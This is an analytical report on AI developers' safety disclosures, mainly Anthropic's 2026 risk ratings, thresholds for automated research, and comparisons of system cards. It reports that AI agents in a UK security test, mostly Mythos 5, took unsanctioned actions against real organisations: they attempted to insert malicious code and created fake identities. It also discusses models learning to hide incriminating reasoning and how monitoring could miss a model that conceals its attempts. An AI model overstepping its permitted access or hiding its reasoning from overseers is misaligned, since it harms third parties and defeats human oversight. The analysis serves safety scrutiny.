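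The argument for early disclosure is that people outside the company share the risk. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's tests, and the public cannot ask about the safeguards on a model it has never heard of. Confidential summaries, such as those that large developers send to California, protect commercial secrets, but independent researchers cannot check them. thezvi welcomed the August report and thought Anthropic had disclosed a lot it did not have to, but was assuming that the company was not silently leaving out the worst.

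As a compromise, Anthropic could publish a short notice within 30 days of a model becoming a default tool for its staff and release the full evidence later. The notice would describe the model's access to sensitive systems and any effect on the latest risk ratings. Anthropic has written that staff usually take several days or weeks to adopt a new model as a default, so most exploratory versions would never need a notice. A notice would have made little difference for Mythos Preview, which the company announced after six weeks anyway. It would matter more for a model like Model 2, which has no public launch.

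## What an account of changed risk has to explain

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". The Next Web reported that the company chose "low" because it was less certain, although it thought its arguments would probably still support "very low". Anthropic did not attribute the change to a more capable model, but readers who saw only the two ratings could easily have concluded that its models had become more dangerous. To prevent that mistake, developers have to publish the reason for a new rating along with the rating.

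### Six reasons for a new rating

| What changed | Example |
|---|---|
| Capability | A new model can guide a novice through a laboratory step that its predecessor always got wrong. |
| Propensity | A new model is no more capable than the last one but lies to users more often about its mistakes. |
| Safeguards | A developer's filters begin to catch a trick that had let users get dangerous answers. |
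| Extent of use | Staff let a model approve changes to security code that people used to check. |
| Definition of the threat | A developer stops counting damage from honest mistakes as misalignment. |
| Evidence | A search of old records shows that a model already in use once attacked a real website. |

The last example is real. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company's website in four test runs. The scan taught Anthropic more about Opus 4.7 without making the model any more dangerous.

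New evidence or a new definition can change a risk rating without changing the danger. The old rating then needs correcting too, because the same evidence or definition would have changed it. If capability, propensity, safeguards or use has changed, however, the old rating may have been right when the company published it.

Several factors behind a risk rating can change at once and offset each other. Anthropic kept its rating for known weapons when it assessed Mythos Preview, a more capable model, partly because its filters had improved. An unchanged rating can therefore need as much explanation as a new one. A rating that stays low because of better filters is only as reliable as those filters.

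### The February and August 2026 ratings

The February ratings below come from the summary table in Anthropic's first Risk Report. thezvi sums up the August rating for known and novel weapons together as low but not negligible.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 | Reason for any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Very low but not negligible | Low | More uncertainty after disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests |
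| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before | The clearest tests no longer register gains in ability |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible, which Anthropic later corrected to low | Low but not negligible | Filters had not run on contractors' chats |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low but not negligible | No clear change in the rating |

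For misalignment, the reason was new evidence, and the decision was close. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and had it review a draft. Its review described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

The definition of this threat also changed. In February, Anthropic called it sabotage and included cases where models "make more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". According to thezvi, the August version explicitly excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. A narrower definition should lower a rating if nothing else changes, so the August risk would have been rated at least as high under the February definition. thezvi objected to the exclusion because much of the damage at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack was incidental, including damage to the company's own training process.

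The rating for automated research also went up a step, though most news coverage led with misalignment. The Next Web reported that Claude now writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic merges into its main codebases. Anthropic thought this made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and METR has since disputed that estimate. Capability and use had both grown, while the tests had become worse at measuring further growth. Anthropic may also have been too confident in its February rating, which METR found it had not adequately supported.

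For novel weapons, Anthropic's description of its models changed much more than its rating did. In February it judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups make such weapons. By August it thought its models might give relevant groups significant help, but the models did not meet its threshold, which it had redefined since February.

One possible explanation is that the rating depends heavily on how often anyone would attempt such an attack. thezvi reports that Anthropic multiplied three estimates:

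- a 1% to 10% chance that a given group tries to develop a weapon much worse than COVID-19
- a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds
- a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident

For one group, the product is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is consistent with about ten groups that might try. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, so a new model could double the chance of success and the total could still be well within the range. Readers would learn of this change only if Anthropic reported it separately from the rating.

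### The contractor chats without biological filters

The correction to the February rating for known weapons involved no new model. Anthropic pays contractors to talk with its models and judge their answers on what it calls human feedback platforms. It first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic from those platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web and thezvi's account of the August report.

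The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic found that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less skilled attackers it worries about. In a footnote, it added that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example in red-teaming, where people deliberately try to provoke dangerous answers.

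The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nothing from these chats reached the reviews that normally follow a suspicious request. The Next Web does not explain what first led Anthropic to the flag, but without those logs, the company could learn what had happened only from the raw transcripts.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people typed during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly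 because most conversations were short.

This is fairly good evidence about ordinary contractors, provided that Sonnet 5 missed little, but weaker evidence about red-teamers. Anthropic says that an attacker could have got in through a red-teaming job, and that their dangerous questions would have looked like normal work. Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. Finding nothing concerning in a sample of that size is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with as many as 34 concerning transcripts among the 378.

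In April, after an outside tip, Anthropic found a separate failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The flaw stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without filters that block biological requests. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

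Anthropic acknowledged that in February it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and that month's risk rating assumed that filters covered people who in fact had none. The company now rates the risk at that time as low, up from the published "very low but not negligible", although it found no sign that anyone had misused the gap. The February rating was a judgement about what could go wrong, and the company may have been lucky, so the lack of evidence of misuse does not show that the risk was as small as it had thought.

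The August rating stayed at low even though Anthropic had closed the gap. The Next Web reported that finding the gap made Anthropic think it more likely that it had missed similar ones elsewhere. This suggests why the rating did not change, since closing one gap would not fix any others.

The correction also changes how the two reports compare. The weapons risk rose from the published February rating but stayed at low compared with the corrected one. A reader who didn't know about the correction might attribute the rise to newer models, when it came from discovering an old fault.

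### What the UK test revealed about Mythos 5

On July 28, 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AI agents in a routine cybersecurity test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters to find out what they could do.

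The agents took 19 such actions in 122 attempts at two challenges, according to the technical report, as quoted in a blog post by Willison (2026). Mythos 5 took most of them. The attacks failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities. AISI had not told the agents to stay off the internet and was unsure when they had understood that their actions were real.

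Mythos 5 was in use by then, and the test began ten days after the coverage date of the August Risk Report. The model had not changed since its release. Anthropic already knew that it was good at hacking, but had less evidence about what it would do to strangers if nothing stopped it.

Anthropic revised its account in stages. In early August, it treated the problem mainly as one of testing, responding that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely. On August 14, it raised the misalignment rating without having reviewed the transcripts of the UK test. On August 31, it wrote about this incident and three incidents of its own. It blamed a failure of operational security and two problems with the models' alignment: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

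Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, but the tests showed how far they could lead. This is a common problem with published lists of bad behaviour, because a brief mention of a tendency can look like a full account of it until someone gives the model more freedom.

Anthropic's own incidents also had a milder explanation. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. A model that believes it is in a simulation may attack a real website by mistake. Anthropic did not extend this assessment to the UK test, where the internet access was deliberate, and promised a separate assessment of that test.

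The milder explanation could still apply to the UK test. Axios reported that AISI was not yet sure to what extent the agents had believed the scenario was fictional. If they did, the test is weaker evidence of what Mythos 5 would knowingly do to strangers.

### Updating an argument claim by claim

In the August report, Anthropic set out its argument about misalignment in eight numbered claims. A developer with a new model could mark which claims in such a list still hold, which need new evidence and which have failed. This would show readers where the old argument had weakened, even if the rating stayed the same.

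The claims fit together through a simple calculation. Anthropic separates misalignment it knows about from misalignment it might have missed. It calls the missed kind pervasive if it would appear across a broad range of situations, and context-dependent if it needs conditions so narrow that tests could miss it. For each kind:

expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

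For known misalignment, the first factor is high because Anthropic has observed it, so the other two must be low for the overall risk to be low. For unknown pervasive misalignment, the risk depends almost entirely on the first factor, because Anthropic claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

| Claim in August 2026 | What happens to it with a more capable model |
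|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately defeat oversight | Needs new evidence before the others, because most of them depend on it |
| 2. Known misalignment does little expected harm | Needs new evidence, because the same bad habit can do more damage |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Partly holds if the new model closely resembles earlier ones, but its training and alignment tests need a fresh look |
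| 4. Unknown severe context-dependent misalignment does little expected harm | At high risk of failing, because it rests partly on models being unable to get every step of a plan right |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment | Needs new evidence, because a more capable model may need fewer attempts |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Fails if the model can hide what it is doing |
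| 7. The list of ways in which misalignment could cause catastrophe is sufficient | Holds unless new abilities or uses add another way |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Mostly holds, because it depends largely on people's motives and on how hard it is to hide a backdoor |

The February report shows how a claim can fail. One of its four main claims was that Opus 4.6 had limited ability both to reason without revealing it and to carry out long software tasks. Six months later, Claim 1 still included the part about hidden reasoning. None of the eight main claims relied on models being bad at long software tasks, although the argument for Claim 4 included a weaker version of that idea. Anthropic had also renumbered and reorganised the claims, so readers had to compare the two lists to see this. It would have helped if Anthropic had marked the old claim as withdrawn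 and given the reason.

Claim 1 matters most because it supports several of the others, and thezvi notes that Anthropic accepts that many of them would fail without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that a model has unknown pervasive misalignment, and that safeguards would miss 40% of the harm, for a product of 0.4%. If the model turned out to be good at hiding its reasoning, its clean test results would be weaker evidence and the safeguards would catch less. If the two figures rose to 5% and 80% as a result, the product would be 4%. The risk would be ten times as high even if the model could do no more damage than before.

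The argument for Claim 5 depends on the model's ability in a different way. Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, and that the company would probably catch at least one. If it has a 5% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, it has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 60. If a more capable model needs only ten attempts, that chance falls to 40%. It would fall further if the model could tell which attempts were likely to go unnoticed. thezvi also doubts that a dangerous attempt would stand out from the lesser misbehaviour that Anthropic already sees and tolerates.

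Claim 3 depends partly on how a particular model was trained, so developers need to check it again for each new model. For example, Anthropic found that the written reasoning of some models had accidentally affected their rewards during reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. By Anthropic's estimate, the error affected 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 0.27% for Opus 4.8 and 2.7% for Mythos 5. The rate did not fall steadily from one model to the next, and Anthropic had previously believed that it had removed almost all sources of the error.

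Splitting an argument into claims also exposes inconsistencies. thezvi pointed out that the total risk cannot be very low, because Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low in Claim 8. Anthropic could reply that its headline rating covers only misalignment that arises naturally, since it uses Claim 8 to justify leaving out the engineered kind. That would be fair, but readers would then need to know that the headline rating excludes a risk the company considers low.

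A list of claims can still give false reassurance. thezvi thought Claim 7 was wrong, because a developer that has prepared for eight dangers has learned little about a ninth. A developer that updates its assessment claim by claim should therefore check whether the list is still complete, and the UK test is a good reason to do so. Anthropic changed its rating because of events in cybersecurity tests, although cyberattacks on outsiders are not one of the main threats in its Risk Reports.

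### A model change statement

A short statement could cover all of this. It should begin with the exact baseline, including the date of the evidence. Anthropic's (2025) pilot sabotage report, for example, was published in October but focused on evidence up to August 20. The statement should also define the rating, since thezvi found no strict definition separating "very low" from "low" or "medium".

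Developers most often leave out what would change their assessment. Anthropic, discussing one way misalignment could cause harm, wrote that it believed it could reduce the danger and would invest the necessary resources if required. thezvi asked when that would be and what the company would then do. Stating the conditions in advance makes it harder for a company to explain away bad news later. The company should also state what evidence would lower a risk rating.

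One example is Heron, an invented model that its developer retrained to be better at laboratory work. All the figures are invented, and the statement would appear with the release on March 1, 2027.

| Part | Statement for the retrained Heron |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Our risk assessment of November 2026 covered Heron as it was on October 20. We rated the risk that it would help someone make a known biological weapon as very low. |
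| What changed | Capability. The new version gives people with basic scientific training much more help. Its filters, its customers, its tendency to refuse and our definition of the threat are the same. |
| Evidence | We asked 120 people to attempt a harmless 20-step substitute for the dangerous work, with filters off. The typical person completed 11 steps with the new Heron, 6 with the old one and 5 with a search engine. With filters on, both versions blocked 98% of dangerous test requests. |
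| New rating | Low, up from very low. By "low" we mean a yearly chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 that Heron makes a catastrophic attack possible. "Very low" means less than 1 in 10,000. |
| Confidence | Moderate. The trial lasted two weeks, and we have not tested what people could do with Heron's help over several months. |
| What would reverse or raise it | We will return to very low if outside testers confirm that new filters block at least 99.8% of dangerous requests. We will move to medium, and suspend access to laboratory advice, if people in a longer trial typically complete 16 steps or if we find any group of customers without working filters. |

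## A risk threshold met by a company and not by one model

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 saying it did not consider the model to have met its automated research threshold. The next day, in a filing for its planned public sale of shares, it wrote that the company had met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic can meet the threshold through the pace of its research as well as the abilities of one model. But most of its rules for publishing new risk analyses apply to individual models, so they fit this case poorly.

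### Two ways to meet the threshold

The current policy contains a replacement test and an acceleration test, and Anthropic reaches the threshold if it meets either one. It meets the replacement test if its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning no more than five times what that staff costs.

The acceleration test has three conditions:

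1. Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. The new rate must be double what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. Automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
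3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The policy includes an example of what doubling means. In a normal year, a developer might use three times as much computing power and improve its algorithms so that each unit of computing does three times as much. Together these give a 9-fold "effective scaleup". At twice the rate of progress, the developer fits two such years into one, for a scale-up of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. An 18-fold scale-up would fall well short, because these gains multiply rather than add:

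rate of progress relative to baseline = log(yearly scale-up) ÷ log(9)

| Yearly scale-up | Rate relative to baseline | Time for effective scale to double |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 1 | 3.8 months |
| 18-fold | 1.3 | 2.9 months |
| 27-fold | 1.5 | 2.5 months |
| 81-fold | 2 | 1.9 months |

A developer would reach 27-fold if its computing power still tripled and its algorithms improved ninefold, twice the usual rate. To reach 81-fold with the same growth in computing power, it would have to improve its algorithms 27-fold in a year, three times the usual rate.

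Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated in July that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and assumed that the new code is as good as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. Even if Kwa is right, progress may have sped up by much less, because researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

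Anthropic has found the acceleration test hard to write. It revised the wording in April and again in July, when it specified that AI would not meet the threshold by only making up for a slowdown. For example, if research would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, and AI brought it back to the old pace, AI would have doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic would not count this doubling because the overall trend would be flat. The company wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds up development further.

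### The filings and the system card

Anthropic began the public part of its share sale on October 26 with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic discussed its research threshold in the statement's risk factors, a long list that warns investors about what could go wrong. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares that passage in the first three versions of the filing.

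| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| September 1 | System card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | The model speeds up internal research in line with current trends |
| October 26 | Registration statement | The company might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| November 2 | First amendment | This has already happened in the past, and the company may "imminently meet" the acceleration test |
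| November 9 | System card for Mythos 5.2 | The model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | The company has met the threshold |

In the November 10 filing, Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It did not name the future models or say how large an acceleration it expected, or when.

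The system card concerns one model, Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic wrote there that it did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) nevertheless reports that the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. METR (2026) tested the model and found it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research. METR's observations date from September 23, almost seven weeks before the release, and are based on ordinary access to the model and some information from Anthropic.

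The acceleration test is about a trend, so no single model can pass or fail it in the same way. Suppose progress without AI's help would be 10 points a year on an index. A company's newest model scores 9 points higher than its best model of six months earlier, which is a rate of 18 points a year, or 1.8 times the baseline. Based on early training results, the company expects to gain another 12 points in the next six months, which is a rate of 24 points a year, or 2.4 times the baseline. The company could then truthfully write that its newest model had not doubled the rate of progress, but that it expected the rate to double in the next six months.

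The policy allows expectations to count, with good reason. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time a model gets a high score on a benchmark, the research behind it is finished, and the company may have been working at the faster pace for months. Zinner points out that a company that waited for the scores could make safety decisions after the work they were supposed to govern. However, a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a score.

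### METR's estimate of the speed-up

Five days before Anthropic announced its decision, METR published an estimate of how much the company's progress had already accelerated. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic let them use its models for free.

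For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators internal data on two main stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. The evaluators could state their main conclusions freely in the report, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative.

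| Question | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| How fast are Anthropic's models improving on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025? | About twice as fast, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |
| How much faster are scores on Anthropic's general capabilities index rising? | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| How does the index result vary with other reasonable ways of analysing the data? | From 1.1 to 2.9 times |
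| What is the result with models from all developers included? | 1.4 times |
| How much of the current acceleration is due to AI? | A majority, perhaps about 80% |

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. From the public models alone, a reader could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate.

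METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, an obvious alternative explanation to automation, had not caused the acceleration. But it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described early signs that it might soon be able to. The estimate could be too high if Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. Scores on the benchmarks are also close to the maximum, and METR was unsure how well the benchmarks reflect ability at less well-defined work.

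The estimate of AI's share of the increase matters for the acceleration test, because a rate that is double the historical one may not be double what people would achieve without AI. If the historical rate is 1, the current rate is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2, and the current rate is only about 1.7 times that. With AI's share still at 80%, the current rate would have to be about 2.7 times the historical rate to be double the rate without AI. That multiple is above METR's central estimate but within its range. The two ratios would be closer together if AI had already helped significantly during the earlier period.

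METR's central figures are therefore close to the threshold but do not clearly pass it, which fits Anthropic's decision to rely on expectations. However, before the company announced that decision, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the assessment and the policy that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by July 15.

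Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to the system card's conclusion because METR had just estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times. METR's estimate covers a series of models, so it doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 met the threshold alone. But the objection is a fair criticism of the card. The card addressed whether Mythos 5.2 alone had doubled the pace of research, which was never the question in the acceleration test, and a reader could easily have concluded that the company was still below the threshold.

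### What the policy requires next

Anthropic's decision probably does not trigger an off-cycle update, because that rule covers released models and models already in internal use. The release of Mythos 5.2 may have triggered the rule separately, but Anthropic analysed that model's risks in its card. The decision would start the 30-day deadline only if it also meant that a model now in internal use posed significantly more risk than any the company had publicly analysed. Anthropic would then have to publish an analysis by December 10, 2026.

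Otherwise, Anthropic doesn't have to report again until its next Risk Report, which must discuss whether the company has crossed its thresholds. That report is due by February 14, 2027, 96 days after the filing. The policy sets no separate deadline for telling the public that the company has crossed a threshold.

It is less clear whether the decision makes any current model "highly capable", Anthropic's term for a model that it concludes has crossed the automated research threshold. If a Risk Report covers such a model and has significant redactions, the company must get an outside review of the whole report. On a literal reading, no current model qualifies, because Anthropic wrote in the card that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, and its decision the next day was about future models and the company's progress.

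If a model counts as highly capable only when it meets the threshold by itself, then meeting the acceleration test would never make a review mandatory, however fast progress became. But Anthropic states in the policy that the whole threshold is meant to reflect its definition of highly capable models. The more sensible reading is that the models driving the acceleration also count as highly capable, although the policy gives no method for identifying them. Anthropic could avoid the question by arranging a full review whether or not one is required, and METR has already reviewed the research sections of both of this year's Risk Reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review of any Risk Report.

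The policy's overview of plans for this threshold mentions outside review but omits the condition about redactions. However, according to a footnote, the overview only summarises commitments made elsewhere, so it probably adds no new ones.

Another part of the policy covers future models. If Anthropic has developed or "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Because this rule covers models that do not exist yet, their absence from the off-cycle rule is harder to dismiss as an oversight. The promise probably doesn't apply now, because OpenAI released a model with a High rating for self-improvement the same month, and Anthropic would struggle to show the required lead.

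Anthropic recommends that companies at this threshold make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers and malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, could not use the companies' models to cause a catastrophe. It does not promise to meet that standard alone. It plans to do ambitious security research and keep complete logs of critical AI development, which AI would search for signs of sabotage or theft. In the filing, Anthropic warned that as it relies more on Claude, people may lose the ability to understand and control some of its work. The logs are meant to reduce that danger, so readers will need to know how complete they are.

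Anthropic wrote in the card that it planned to publish more soon on trends in acceleration, and in the filing that it was still assessing the data and the implications of meeting the threshold. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. By December 2, Anthropic had not changed the policy's wording to settle these questions.

### A share-sale filing as a place for safety news

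A registration statement has one advantage over a system card because investors can sue over a material misstatement or omission in it, and under US law the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. The sums at stake are also large. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, covers a proposed sale of 825 million shares, including some from existing holders, at $70 to $78 each, or between $58 billion and $64 billion in total. Penalties under California's SB 53 are far smaller, and the law exempts honest, reasonable mistakes.

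This liability encourages a company to disclose bad news, since a warning in the risk factors makes it harder for investors to claim later that the company hid the danger. That may explain why Anthropic's filing included an announcement that its own policy did not clearly require. The announcement is weaker evidence that the company was certain, because an unnecessary warning does a company little harm. The liability also applies to the version of the filing in force when the sale goes ahead, and Anthropic can change drafts before then.

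An investor mainly needs to know whether the threshold might lead to delays, costs or lawsuits, while a safety researcher needs the forecasts behind the decision and the safeguards that will follow from it. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, argued that securities rules assume the worst outcome is financial. Someone harmed by a model could not use investors' rights to demand either kind of information.

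The news was also easy to miss. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes such filings as mostly repetitive boilerplate that nobody will read, apart from a few important parts. The November 2 warning appeared in an amendment mainly about Anthropic's third-quarter results. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported the warning, along with the loss and about $895 billion in computing and other commitments. METR published its assessment as a separate document with a plain title, and the general press covered it the same day, including Scripps News in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

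Rules on publicity before a share sale may have made Anthropic cautious about a separate announcement. But the filing was already public, so Anthropic could have added a dated entry to the policy page that quoted the decision and linked to the filing. That would have informed safety researchers without making any new claim.

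## What comparing system cards can and cannot show

A reader who compares two system cards can see which tests the developer has added, dropped or changed, and where its wording has become more or less confident. It is much harder to tell whether the new model is more dangerous, even from test scores, because a small change to a test can reverse the apparent result.

This happened with Anthropic's virology scores in the summer of 2026. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of multiple-choice questions that include images. Shortly before it released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, Anthropic updated the test so that newer models could use their settings for thinking and effort. It gave scores on both versions for two earlier models:

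| Model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 0.58 |

On the new version of the virology test, Mythos 5.1 scores slightly higher than Opus 5 and slightly lower than Mythos 5. Comparing its new score with the other two models' old scores would reverse both results. Anthropic considers all these differences too small to matter for weapons risk. Human experts average 0.221, far below all three models.

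### How to read two cards side by side

It is easiest to compare cards one threat at a time. The reader should:

1. Note the date of each card and any later corrections. Two days after publishing the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the model's name on several charts and the effort setting behind one of its best results.
2. Match each test by name and version, and use scores from the same card where possible.
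3. Check which form of the model took the test. Developers often test a "helpful-only" version, which they have trained not to refuse, and sometimes an early snapshot rather than the finished model.
4. Compare the tools, time and computing power that the model had.
5. Compare the number of attempts, and whether the score is an average or the best result.
6. Compare the safeguards on the released products separately from the test scores.
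7. List every test that the developer added, dropped or reworded, with any reason it gave.

The number of attempts a model gets can affect its score more than which model is being tested. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight. A developer that switched from reporting the average to reporting the best of eight could raise the same model's score almost sixfold.

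### The biology entries for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Opus 5 less than two months before Mythos 5.1. The table compares the two models on chemical and biological weapons. It draws on the Opus 5 system card and the later Mythos 5.1 card, for which Anthropic tested the two models against each other.

| Entry | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions, new version | 0.55 | 0.58 |
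| Designing RNA sequences | Lower typical score | Higher typical score, with slightly less variation |
| Predicting how RNA sequences perform | About the same | About the same |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble | Slightly ahead in two of five set-ups | Ahead in two of five set-ups |
| Tests with people | No section of their own | Expert red-teaming, a team exercise and a trial by Anthropic's science fellows |
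| Biology safeguards | Narrower | Wider restrictions on research that could have harmful uses |

In the RNA test, the model gets sequences with scores from an experiment it knows nothing about. It must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has given the same task to 57 people since 2018. Each model made eight attempts. Mythos 5.1 typically predicted scores for all the sequences better than 90% of the people did, and one of its attempts beat the best of them. Anthropic concluded that the model matched the top performers in the US labour market, which is easier to defend for the best attempt than for the average one.

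Results on the virus-shell test, which concerns a harmless virus used in gene therapy, depend on what the model has to work with. Mythos 5.1 did best of all the models when it had to rely on its own knowledge, but fell slightly behind Opus 5 when it could train a prediction tool on data about a related virus. If Anthropic had reported only one set-up, readers would have seen either a clear gain or a small decline. Anthropic examined both models' reasoning and decided that the decline did not reflect weaker ability.

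The tests with people are the hardest to compare. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates each teamed up with an expert in using language models and planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant diseases and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

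This is arguably the most worrying result in the biology section, because Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns whether a model can replace rare specialists. Anthropic agreed that generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario. It still judged Mythos 5.1 below the threshold because of weaknesses across its tests with people, such as poor strategic judgement and few original ideas. Without a matching exercise for Opus 5, comparing the two cards cannot show whether the generalists' success was new.

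Overall, the entries support Anthropic's description of "modest capability gains". They are also consistent with almost no change in the abilities that matter most for a weapon.

### What the comparison can reveal

Cards are more informative about a developer's methods. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explained that it had not run its automated tests of AI research skill, because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them. This explanation is reasonable, but a reader who noticed only the missing scores might suspect the company of hiding something.

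Anthropic also plans to drop a test in which models design DNA fragments that could get past the screening at gene synthesis companies. It has lost confidence in the grading, which can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that would not produce a working virus. High scores were not the reason this time, since Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten viruses.

Uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, are a third kind of test that has disappeared, with less explanation. Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of that card, average scores in the virology trial ranged from 0.27 for a control group to 0.68 for people with the strongest form of the model. In the September card, Anthropic mentions uplift trials among its methods but reports no result with a control group.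 It says that it may skip such trials for models that do not push the frontier. That exception fits Mythos 5.1 poorly, since Anthropic calls it its most capable model in the same card.

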